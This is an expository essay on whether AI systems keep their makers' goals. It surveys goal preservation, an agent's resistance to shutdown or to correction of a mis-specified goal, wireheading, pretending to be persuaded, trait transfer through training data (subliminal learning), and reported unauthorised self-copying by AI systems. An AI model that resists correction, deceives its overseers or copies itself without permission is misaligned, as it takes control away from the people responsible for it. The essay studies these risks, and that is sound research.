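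The program changed its methods but never its goal. The rules of checkers determine who has won, and nothing the program learned could alter them. Wiener thought that this kind of learning needs a fixed test of success. Without one, the player is like Alice at the croquet match in Wonderland, where the hoops walk about, the Queen keeps changing the rules, and winning means nothing. Samuel lost to his program, but it did not escape his purpose, because he had built it to learn to win. A machine that could also rewrite the test of winning might escape its maker's purpose.

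### Judging a new goal by the old one

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a machine that could rewrite itself would normally keep its goal. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), he thought any efficient goal-directed system would tend to improve itself, acquire resources, avoid being shut down and protect its goal from change, whatever that goal was and even if nobody had programmed these tendencies into it. He called them drives. *Instrumental succession* explains that he meant dispositions, not feelings, but critics still objected to his writing that machines "want" and "try". Partly for this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom restated the drives in 2012 as instrumental values, which help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals.

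Suppose the daughter's final goal is to keep the printing firm open, and someone offers her a pill that would make her care only about painting. She can foresee that after taking it she would sell the firm, buy a studio and be delighted. But she refuses, because she has to decide now, while she still cares about the firm. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives Bostrom's general version of this argument, that agents are more likely to achieve their present final goals if they still have those goals in the future.

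The argument has exceptions, because giving up a goal can be the best way to achieve it. The daughter who works only for her mother's approval might take a pill that gave her real pride in the family name, if nothing would please her mother more. A machine might change its goal because its engineers would otherwise switch it off and replace it with one that pursued the original goal even less.

The argument also applies to an agent's goals as a whole, not to each one separately. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues similarly that staying alive may help an agent achieve one of its goals without helping it achieve the whole set. Keeping a goal may also serve that goal without serving the whole set. A man who enjoys smoking for its own sake but also wants to see his grandchildren grow up could rationally take a pill that removed his desire to smoke, because his desires taken together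 favour taking it.

One question is how many agents would behave as Omohundro expected. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a convergent instrumental goal as one that an agent with randomly generated final goals would be more likely than not to pursue. The randomness represents our ignorance of what the agent wants. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow also considers agents with randomly selected basic desires, and he finds that rationality inclines them to preserve those desires. This is good evidence about a hypothetical population of agents, but engineers do not choose goals at random. Sharadin adds in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

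### Would a better mind want better things?

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that intelligence and final goals are largely independent. If so, a very intelligent agent's permanent goal could be a harmful one. In Sharadin's wording, there are no restrictions in principle on what an arbitrarily intelligent agent might aim at. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

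In the classical tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, the will seeks what the intellect presents to it as good. A better intellect should make fewer mistakes about what is good, so a mind far better than ours should want better things than we do, and would see that making paperclips is not worth using up the universe. Defenders of orthogonality disagree and usually side with Hume, who held that reason discovers facts and finds means but cannot supply an end by itself. On his view, a machine that knew everything about human suffering would know how to relieve it and how to cause it, but would have no motive to do either unless it already cared.

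The story of Satan is awkward for the classical side, because tradition makes him one of the most intelligent creatures. Aquinas could reply that Satan, like the thief, wanted something good and went wrong by not considering it in the light of God's rule. But he would then be admitting that a very powerful intellect may fail to consider what matters most, which is most of what Bostrom's argument requires. The orthogonality thesis is only that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, and it doesn't address how likely anyone is to build one.

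### Three agents and a medical robot

Whether a machine would protect its goal also depends on how it evaluates its options. Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) for idealised agents that can change themselves in any way at any time. Such an agent's goal is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does after any course of events.

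One example begins with a generally intelligent program that plays chess by typing its moves. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, and it scores points for winning. Then it finds a bug that lets it type a command changing its utility function to one that gives the top score whatever happens. It no longer needs to win or even play, only to make sure that nobody changes the function back.

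Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent. In their formulas below, *t* is the present moment and hₖ is everything that has happened up to moment *k*. The agent's present utility function is uₜ, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have just after moment *k*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. E is the expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability, and Σ adds up the scores for every moment from *t* onwards.

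| Agent | Value of an action | Policy it expects to follow later |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ)] | Its present one |
| Ignorant | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)] | Its present one |
| Realistic | E[Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ)] | The one it will really have after any rewriting |

The hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have then. The other two use their current function, but only the realistic agent takes into account that rewriting itself will change its behavior.

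Suppose a medical robot scores 1 for each patient it cures, and will cure 10 in the next 1,000 seconds. It could rewrite itself to score 1 for each second it spends idle, but it would then cure nobody. For simplicity, assume that every second counts equally and that scoring stops after 1,000 seconds.

| Agent | Value of staying as it is | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 1,000 | Rewrites itself |
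| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | Stays as it is |

The hedonistic robot compares 1,000 idle seconds, scored by the later function, with 10 cures. It is like a man who would take a drug that made him pleased with everything. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent can do no better than adopt a function that gives every situation the top score of 1. Its total is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, or 100 if γ is 0.99. In the worst case, the agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its score and might be hard to stop. In milder cases, it would not mind being shut down. The proof holds even if the agent correctly predicts its later behaviour.

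The ignorant robot doesn't consider how the rewrite would change it. It expects to go on curing patients either way, so it values both options at 10 and might choose either. It has no wish to change, but it could ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

The realistic robot foresees that it would cure nobody, and its current utility function gives no value to a future without cures. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its first utility function, it will keep acting as well as possible by that function, however often it rewrites itself. At each step of the proof, the agent is still choosing well and considers a new policy that would choose badly after some event. Because the agent gives every event some probability, the new policy has a lower expected value than the old one, so the agent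 will not adopt it. It may still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their first function, since that is what they maximise. The result is useful because it shows that Omohundro's drive appears only in agents that foresee the effects of rewriting and judge them by their present goals. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each change would do to it. It covers only changes to the agent, so it does not rule out the chess program altering the chessboard software to report wins that never took place.

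### The goal that the argument protects

The realistic agent keeps the goal it actually has, whether or not its makers intended it. Suppose the hospital wanted healthy patients, but the engineers wrote a function that counts discharges. The robot discharges 10 people, 4 of them too soon. An engineer notices and offers to rewrite the function to count people who are still well a year later. The repaired robot would discharge only 6 people, which is a loss of 4 under its present function. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the repair, just as it did to refuse the rewrite that would have made it idle.

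According to Everitt and colleagues, one drawback of realistic agents is that they will resist if their designers get the first utility function wrong and try to change it. This problem can remain even if the function is designed to improve as the agent learns what people value. A realistic agent may want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning, because any later version of the function is a worse guide when judged by the present one. The argument that an agent will keep its first goals is therefore reassuring to its makers only if they get those goals right the first time. If training has given the machine some other goal, the same reasoning implies that it will keep that goal.

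*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) treats such tendencies as structural features for makers to manage rather than failures they could eliminate. An agent might also become impossible to correct even if it never resists. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), which builds on work by Wang and colleagues, describes changes that improve a machine's present performance but damage its ability to learn later. Its makers could keep correcting it, but the machine would no longer draw the right general lesson from the corrections.

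The mother in the printing firm could face this kind of resistance. If she discovered that her daughter cared only for approval and tried to talk her into caring about the firm, the daughter might pretend to be persuaded, because pretending would win her the most approval.

### Can an agent drop a goal without being irrational?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is about taking suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is about choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent doesn't violate it by dropping a goal, because the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has. It hasn't yet failed while it has the goal, and by the time it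 fails, it no longer has that goal.

Southan defended *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum. One critic there simplified an example from the article. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is rejecting something she needs to get it. Southan and his co-authors had answered a similar objection by arguing that setting oneself up to fail is normally irrational, but not when the missing means is the goal itself.

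Other critics thought the article had described a short-sighted agent. One of them distinguished an agent that scores each future day by the goals it will have on that day from one that scores every future day by the goals it has today. Only the second has a reason to keep its current goals. This distinction is very close to the one between the hedonistic and the realistic agent. Southan answered that his argument was not about hedonistic agents. He accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and he was not predicting that machines would abandon their goals. He claimed only that a machine that did so would not be making a mistake about means.

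The disagreement seems to depend on what the goal is about. A man who wants to eat when he is hungry loses nothing by taking a pill that removes his hunger. But a father who wants his children to be safe would not take a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if he knew he would never regret it. The timing argument is plausible for hunger but much less so for the father, because he wants something to happen in the world and not just to be free of an unmet desire. Makers mostly want machines with goals like the father's.

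Southan can still say that a machine need not have goals of that sort. In the same discussion he accepted there may be good reasons to expect real machines to protect their goals. He thinks those reasons come from facts about the machines people are likely to build, whereas Bostrom wanted a conclusion that would hold for any rational agent, however alien.

### Trusting a cleverer successor

A realistic agent has to predict what its rewritten self would do. This is difficult if the new version is cleverer, because an agent that could work out all its successor's decisions in advance would hardly need the successor. Like its own makers, the agent needs some general reason to trust a mind it cannot follow in detail.

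In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff study agents that approve successors very like themselves, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most obvious way to set this up runs into a logical problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from certain axioms that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, so it tries to show that they will all be safe because the successor will act only with a proof of safety, and whatever the axioms prove is true.

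The agent cannot prove the second premise. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the axioms prove that a particular statement is true if it is provable from them, they also prove the statement itself. If they proved this for every statement, they would therefore prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1. So unless its axioms are inconsistent, the agent cannot show that they are trustworthy, and it cannot approve a successor that relies on them as much as the agent itself does.

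A self-rewriting agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own, but then each new version can prove less than the one that built it. An agent that could weaken its axioms only a hundred times would have no successor it could trust after a hundred rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle but thought they had only partly solved the underlying puzzle.

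The obstacle affects agents that insist on proof, but Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, noticed that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) try to build on his observation in *Understanding Trust*. They say that one version of an agent trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second. Their simplest theorem assumes that results depend only on how the agent behaves, not on how it thinks. For example, a robot that could rewire itself with a soldering iron could instead pretend to do so and then behave exactly as the rewired robot would. Both plans have the same results, so the robot never has a reason to prefer actually rewiring itself.

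Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because it is about an agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation. No real agent could plan its response to everything in advance, and an agent that did would never have to trust a later version of itself. Their next theorem is about an agent that makes its decisions one at a time, but it has to assume that the decisions already fit together well, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then try more modest assumptions, and present all the results as sketches.

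These difficulties suggest that a self-rewriting agent might want to keep its goal but make mistakes when rewriting itself, or refuse improvements because it could not be sure of them. They do not show that it would abandon the goal.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

An agent might also leave its goal untouched and find that the goal no longer makes sense. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an agent's picture of what exists its *ontology*. The paper's example is an agent with a classical view of physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its new ontology may not include them at all. It has to work out what its goal now refers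 to before it can plan. A missionary whose only aim is to save souls faces the same kind of crisis if he stops believing in souls.

Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of what the agent's sensors receive, since new theories do not change that. De Blanc thinks this is a poor solution because makers care about the world, and the signals only stand in for it. An agent with such a goal might also find it easier to tamper with the signals.

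De Blanc suggests a way to translate the goal. Suppose an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at one of the ends. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. His program looks for the translation between the old and new models of the corridor that makes their predictions agree as closely as possible about what each movement does and what the agent will see. It matches each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most of us would expect.

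The match is less clear in the middle of the corridor. The program matches the new third square about half to the old second square and half to the old third. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old second square, it would now value standing on the new third square about half as much, which doesn't seem to be what it originally wanted. De Blanc presents his method as a first attempt. It works only for a limited class of simple models, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones.

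The realistic agent refuses a rewrite because its present utility function gives the result a low score. When that function no longer applies to the world as the agent understands it, the agent cannot use it to score anything, including translations of the old goal into its new understanding. Several translations might each be a reasonable version of that goal.

### Could it decide that its goal was not worth having?

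Totschnig (2020) goes much further in *Fully Autonomous AI*. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without human guidance, even when its goal is fixed. Totschnig uses the word in Kant's stronger sense of giving oneself the law. He thinks a machine with a general understanding of the world could be autonomous in this sense, and he gives two arguments against the view that a rational agent never changes its final goal.

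Totschnig's first argument extends de Blanc's problem to every goal. The philosopher Steve Petersen had asked whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip once the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might use it. If the machine decides that it isn't, it will stop before it gets that far. Petersen thought an exact technical description of the wire might avoid the question. Totschnig answers that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. If someone ordered us to collect phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off, we would have to give up or guess what the person would have wanted instead. Totschnig says the words of the goal may stay the same, but nobody can predict what a very intelligent machine will eventually take them to mean.

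In his second argument, he claims that such a machine would know what goals are. It would understand that we have reason to pursue a goal only if some value supports it, so it would ask whether its own goal was valid. He considers four possible sources of values: the objective world, reason, evolution and the individual will. In each case, he expects the machine to change its goal once it finds values there.

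The weak point is the step from understanding a reason to acting on it. Someone who learns that sexual desire evolved to spread genes does not usually lose the desire. The realistic robot might likewise understand that philosophers consider its goal groundless without taking this as a reason to change it. In a reply to Totschnig, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* explains that the usual argument assumes an entity that cares only about maximising its utility function and is clever enough to foresee what changing it would do. Totschnig has not shown that such an entity would change its goal, but he has given some reason to doubt that a mind with general understanding would be like this, since human beings are the only minds we know with general understanding and they sometimes reconsider what they live for.

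Bostrom and others reply that people change their final goals because evolution left them with a jumble of competing desires, and that a well-designed machine need not have such a jumble. This may explain why a man gives up politics when he is tired of it, but it explains less convincingly why he would give it up after discovering that the cause was unjust.

Aquinas drew a similar line between angels and human beings. He thought the fallen angels could never repent, because an angel grasps at once everything that bears on its choice and can discover nothing later that might change its mind. Human beings reason from one point to the next, so they can always come across something new. Bostrom's paperclip-maker resembles an angel in this respect, although it keeps learning facts, while Totschnig's machine resembles us.

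Some machines might change course without rewriting themselves. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical advanced assistant built from a language model. When the assistant finishes part of a task, it asks why it was doing that part and remembers that the user wanted it done. It may then ask why it follows users' goals at all. If it concludes that it has misunderstood what it really wants, the argument for goal preservation gives it no reason to go back, because it believes it has discovered its goal rather than changed it.

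Totschnig concludes that we need not fear a machine that turns the universe into paperclips, and that we cannot hope for a superhuman servant that will always stay under our control. The first conclusion is less certain, because a machine that chose its own goal could still choose a terrible one.

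## What happens to a maker's purposes when its creations reproduce?

Reproduction is harder to supervise than self-modification. A machine that rewrites itself can check the new version against its present goal before making the change. Offspring can differ from their parents by accident, and the first maker may be dead or far away by the time the differences matter. The mother in the printing firm shaped her daughter's upbringing, but she will have less say in how her grandchildren are raised and none in how later generations are.

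### Watches that make watches

Kant thought that machines could not raise this problem because they cannot reproduce. In section 65 of *The Critique of Judgement* (1790, English translation 1914), he says that one wheel in a watch moves another but does not produce it, and that a watch does not produce other watches by organising outside material. It also cannot replace a missing part or repair itself. A tree can do all of these things. He explained that a machine has only the power to move, while a living thing also has a formative power, which it passes on to the matter it takes in.

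In *Natural Theology* (1802), the English clergyman William Paley imagined a watch that could reproduce. A man crossing a heath finds a watch and infers that it had a maker. He then discovers that it contains moulds, lathes and files, which it uses to make another watch like itself as it runs. Paley thought this should only increase the man's admiration for the maker. The first watch causes the second only as a stream causes the grinding of corn, and nobody thinks the stream designed the mill. Paley argued that even if every watch came from an earlier one, with no first watch, the series would still need a designer, just as a chain needs something to hang from however many links it has.

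This is a good argument as long as the copies are exact. Every watch in the line then has the same design and keeps time because somebody once wanted it to. But suppose the moulds wear, so that each watch differs slightly from its parent, and some differences lead a watch to produce more offspring. After enough generations the watches could have features nobody planned and might no longer tell the time.

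### Butler's engines and Victor's fear

In 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, applied Darwin's new theory to machines. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich quote his prediction that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

In Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a philosopher of an imaginary country argues that machines could reproduce through human beings. Red clover needs bumblebees to reproduce, he observes, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. People don't have to want machines to rule for this to happen. Each owner scraps an engine when a better one comes along because he profits from it, so the engines that serve people best multiply, and eventually people cannot live without them. The philosopher persuades his countrymen, who destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.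 Another writer in the novel objects that machines are only extra limbs, as a spade lengthens the forearm, which would mean that there is no separate creature to escape.

If Butler's philosopher is right, machines can escape their makers' purposes without disobeying anyone. Each engine does what its owner bought it for, but the owners together produce a result none of them wanted.

Victor Frankenstein worries about offspring for a different reason. His creature has promised to go to the wilds of South America with the companion Victor is building for him, and never trouble people again. But Victor reflects that she has promised nothing and may refuse to honour an agreement made before she existed. Even if she honours it, the two may have children, and "a race of devils" may one day threaten humankind. He destroys her because of these fears.

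Victor has not shown that the creatures' children would be devils. The creature says that misery made him violent, so children with affectionate parents might have been harmless. Victor also never considers making the female creature infertile, although he is assembling her body himself. But he is right that an agreement with the creature would bind only the creature. Somebody would have to win over each new generation.

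### A machine that carries its own description

In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine can make another as complicated as itself. This had been unclear because a factory is usually more complicated than its products, which suggests that each generation of machines would be simpler than the last. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which Arthur Burks completed from von Neumann's papers, appeared in 1966.

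In one version, von Neumann's machine moves about in a large store of loose parts. It has four components. The *description* is a coded list of instructions for building a machine. The *constructor* reads a description and builds whatever it describes. The *copier* duplicates a description without carrying out its instructions. The *controller* has the constructor build the new machine and the copier duplicate the description, then puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. If the description is of a constructor, a copier and a controller, the offspring has everything its parent had and can reproduce in the same way.

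Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine uses the machine's description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. The description therefore does not have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end. Living cells turned out to do something similar with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

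Offspring inherit errors in the description because of this double use. Suppose a fault garbles one instruction, so that it now calls for a short arm. The constructor follows it and builds a machine with a short arm. The copier duplicates it as faithfully as it would the correct instruction, so the next generation has short arms too. If an arm instead snaps during construction, the description is undamaged, and the machine's own offspring will be sound if it can still build them.

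Most errors in the instructions for the constructor, copier or controller would leave the offspring unable to reproduce, so those errors would die out. But von Neumann noted that the instructions could also include an extra device that has no part in reproduction. An error there changes what the machine does but leaves it able to reproduce. This is a problem for the maker, because the extra device is probably the reason for building the machine. If someone builds self-copying machines to sweep floors, for example, a fault in the brush can be passed on indefinitely because it doesn't stop the machines from copying themselves.

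Von Neumann's machine organises outside material into another machine, which Kant said a watch could not do. It doesn't refute Paley's argument for a designer, because von Neumann designed it.

### Copying what a thing does

Wiener described a way to copy a machine without knowing how it is built. He distinguished a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an *operative image*, which does what the original does. Pygmalion's statue was only a pictorial image of the woman he wanted until the gods brought it to life. An operative image need not look like its original. For example, a circuit printed in metallic ink can do the work of one made of wires.

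In Wiener's method, an engineer has a "black box" whose inside she cannot examine and a "white box" whose behaviour she can adjust with many dials. She feeds the same random electrical noise into both, and a comparison of their outputs sets the dials. Random noise will in time resemble any signal, so a white box that matches the black box's response to noise should match its response to any input. How closely it matches depends on the number of dials and the precision of the parts.

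The white box can then serve as the model for another copy. Wiener points out that any inaccuracy in the first copy becomes part of the pattern for the second, which may add inaccuracies of its own. A later copy can match the one before it perfectly and still be an inaccurate copy of the first machine. An inspector who compares each copy only with the one before may therefore miss small differences that have added up to a large one.

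### A preference hidden in numbers

Engineers now make something like operative images of AI models when they train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a student could acquire a trait from outputs that seemed unrelated to it. According to Hughes in *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, the journal version appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

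*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experiments work. The experimenters tell the teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train the student model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favourite animal. In the original experiments, one student named owls in 12 per cent of its answers before training on numbers from an owl-loving teacher, and in more than 60 per cent afterwards. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers change the student because it shares the teacher's base model, not because they carry a message that any reader could decode.

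Later experiments show that the effect is real but unreliable. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on 10,000 lists and asked it 50 questions, 100 times each. Before training, it mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. They used low-rank adaptation, a training method that needs relatively little computing power. It leaves the model's original internal numbers unchanged and adds a small set of adjustable changes to them. The method's "rank" limits how complex those changes can be.

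| Rank of the adaptation | Answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|
| No training | 8.9% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 256 | 22.0% |

The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues let training change all the model's internal numbers. It also depended on the opening instruction. The figures in the table are for a student told in both training and testing that it was Qwen, its real name. Without that instruction in the test, the figure never rose above 13.1 per cent. When the student was told in both stages that it was ChatGPT, the figure reached 97.9 per cent. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

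Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is usually absent when training can change the whole model. But they found that more data can produce strong transfer, and so can penalties meant to limit how far a student changes. They suggest that these penalties favour simple changes, which helps transmit the hidden bias. If they are right, some ordinary precautions against unwanted change make this kind worse. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that random numbers and gibberish carried a bias better than medical text did, so using dull or meaningless training data does not prevent transfer either.

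*Subliminal Steering* (2026) presents a more reliable way to transfer a bias, which does not need low-rank adaptation and can pass on whole phrases. Nief and colleagues' findings therefore seem to hold for the original method but not for every related one. Someone trying to plant a trait could probably do better than the first experiments did.

These experiments show that inspecting what passes between two machines may not reveal everything the second one inherits. But a liking for wolves is very different from a goal that would lead a machine to act against its makers. The experiments also cover only one step from teacher to student, so they don't show that a trait would last through many generations.

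### When altered copies spread

Whether an inherited change remains rare depends on how well the altered machines reproduce. Wiener lists three facts behind natural selection, none of which involves what anyone wants: offspring resemble their parents, offspring also differ from their parents in ways that can be inherited, and some of these differences affect survival.

Suppose a company releases self-copying floor sweepers. In each generation, every machine that sweeps as designed makes one new machine and then wears out. A fraction *u* of these new machines contain an error that makes them neglect sweeping. Each altered machine produces 1 + *s* offspring on average, all of them altered. The altered machines have a reproductive advantage if *s* is positive, perhaps because they use the time they save to make more copies, and a disadvantage if *s* is negative.

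Let *r* be the number of altered machines divided by the number of faithful ones. For every faithful machine in one generation, there are 1 − *u* faithful ones in the next. The altered machines in the next generation are the (1 + *s*)*r* offspring of altered parents and the *u* new errors. The new ratio is therefore

r′ = ((1 + s)r + u) / (1 − u).

The table gives the number of altered machines for every 100 faithful ones, starting with no altered machines (*r* = 0) and with one error per thousand copies (*u* = 0.001).

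| Generation | 5% advantage (s = 0.05) | No difference (s = 0) | 5% disadvantage (s = −0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 40 | 12.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| 80 | 103 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| 120 | 769 | 12.8 | 2.0 |

In this simple model, the company builds only sweepers, 999 in every 1,000 copies are faithful, and errors are never reversed. If the altered machines have a 5 per cent advantage in reproducing, they become the majority after about 80 generations. If they have a 5 per cent disadvantage, they settle at about 2 for every 100 faithful machines, because new errors replace the altered machines that die out. If there is no difference, they still become the majority after about 693 generations, through the accumulation of errors.

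More accurate copying helps less than one might expect. If the company cut the error rate tenfold, to one in 10,000, altered machines with a 5 per cent advantage would still become the majority after about 128 generations, only 48 generations later than before. The company would do better to choose which machines may reproduce. If an inspector destroyed one in ten altered machines in every generation before they could make copies, the survivors' advantage would not make up for the losses, and the altered machines would remain below 2 for every 100 faithful ones. Inspection could therefore miss nine altered machines in ten and still protect the company's purpose, as long as the inspector could recognise the fault and had the power to act on it.

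### Breeding or running wild

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection. Developers produce many different systems and base new ones on old ones. Even a system trained from scratch may reuse an earlier design or earlier data. Some systems also spread more widely than others. Hendrycks expects the most successful to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at the expense of others. They can do this without intending to, just like the genes that Dawkins said we could rebel against.

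Hendrycks presents a speculative story in which companies give AI agents both goals and rules. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less careful company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so Hendrycks expects it to perform better and other companies to copy it. He concludes that well-behaved agents will lose ground even if some developers succeed in building them. In the formula's terms, he thinks competition makes *s* positive for unscrupulous agents. Whether it does must depend partly on the courts, since few companies will copy an agent that exposes its owner to ruinous fines.

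Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, since they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. But people have often killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, so many breeds are docile. On this view, whether selfishness evolves depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. By the same test, AI systems are domesticated, since people decided to build GPT-5 and GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

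In a 2026 paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly contrast "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The contrast appears in the paper's abstract, which The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* reprints. They are less confident than Boudry and Friederich that the breeders will stay in charge. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes and answers several of their objections.

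One objection is that people bred animals for traits that don't affect our ability to control them, such as fur colour or the taste of milk, but we breed AI systems for intelligence, the trait that gives us control over animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This shows that skill doesn't always bring a desire to dominate, but chess programs are a weak test because they can only choose moves on a board. An agent that can write software and use other computers would be a better test.

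Another objection is that nobody controls the breeding as a whole. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose internal numbers are public, and some people will select for deception or attack. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan, and that breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AI systems will develop the same selfish character. This is a fair reply to the prediction that machines will take over, but it is less reassuring for the original maker. If a criminal adapts a company's model for fraud, a human still decides which copies continue, but that human is the criminal, and the copies no longer serve the company's purpose.

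The inspector in the worked example had to recognise the altered machines. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, largely concedes this, but points out that dog breeders knew nothing about genes and still got the dogs they wanted. Dogs, however, do not work out what the breeder is looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system that hides its selfishness must be selfish already, so deception cannot explain how it became selfish. They are right about deliberate deception, but an altered copy could also pass inspection without intending anything, if its fault appears only in situations the inspector never tests.

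Both sides agree that AI systems that reproduced without human control would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing them. Müller and colleagues write that current AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to copy themselves without authorisation. They say such copying would make evolution possible, but do not claim that these systems are evolving yet.

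The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". They want this because a partial measure against evolving machines would favour the copies that could evade it, as heavy use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees that runaway systems would be very hard to eradicate, but he expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, that neither side wins permanently. The company that made the sweepers might survive such a contest, but its runaway machines would sweep floors only if sweeping happened to help them make copies.

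## Do trained AI systems keep to their makers' purposes?

A machine can miss its maker's purpose by doing what its maker asked. Norbert Wiener explained this danger with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A soldier back from India shows an English couple a dried paw that grants its owner three wishes, and the father wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where their son works comes to tell them that their son has died in an accident there and that the company, without admitting responsibility, offers them £200. They wish their son back, hear his ghost knocking at the door, and use the last wish to send it away.

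Wiener expected learning machines to be as literal-minded as magic in stories, which grants what you ask for, not what you meant or should have asked for. A machine that plays a war game to win will win by the rules of the game, even if this wipes out its own side, unless the definition of victory includes survival. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, also describes a bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by the cost of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

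The factory has no goal that competes with its owner's. It escapes his purpose only in the weakest sense, and the fault is his, because he chose a poor proxy for what he wanted. Wiener pointed out that people usually get what they want by checking their progress and turning back before it is too late. They can't do this if a machine acts too fast for them or if they can't inspect its work until it finishes. He said he would hate to ride in the first automobile steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over.

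### Selecting for behaviour

Wiener assumed that people could put a purpose into a machine, even if it was the wrong one. The makers of current AI systems cannot do this directly, because they train the systems instead of writing them line by line. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, a program gives the model some text, compares its prediction of what comes next with what came next, and changes the numbers slightly to make the right prediction more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages often use reinforcement learning, in which a person or a program scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

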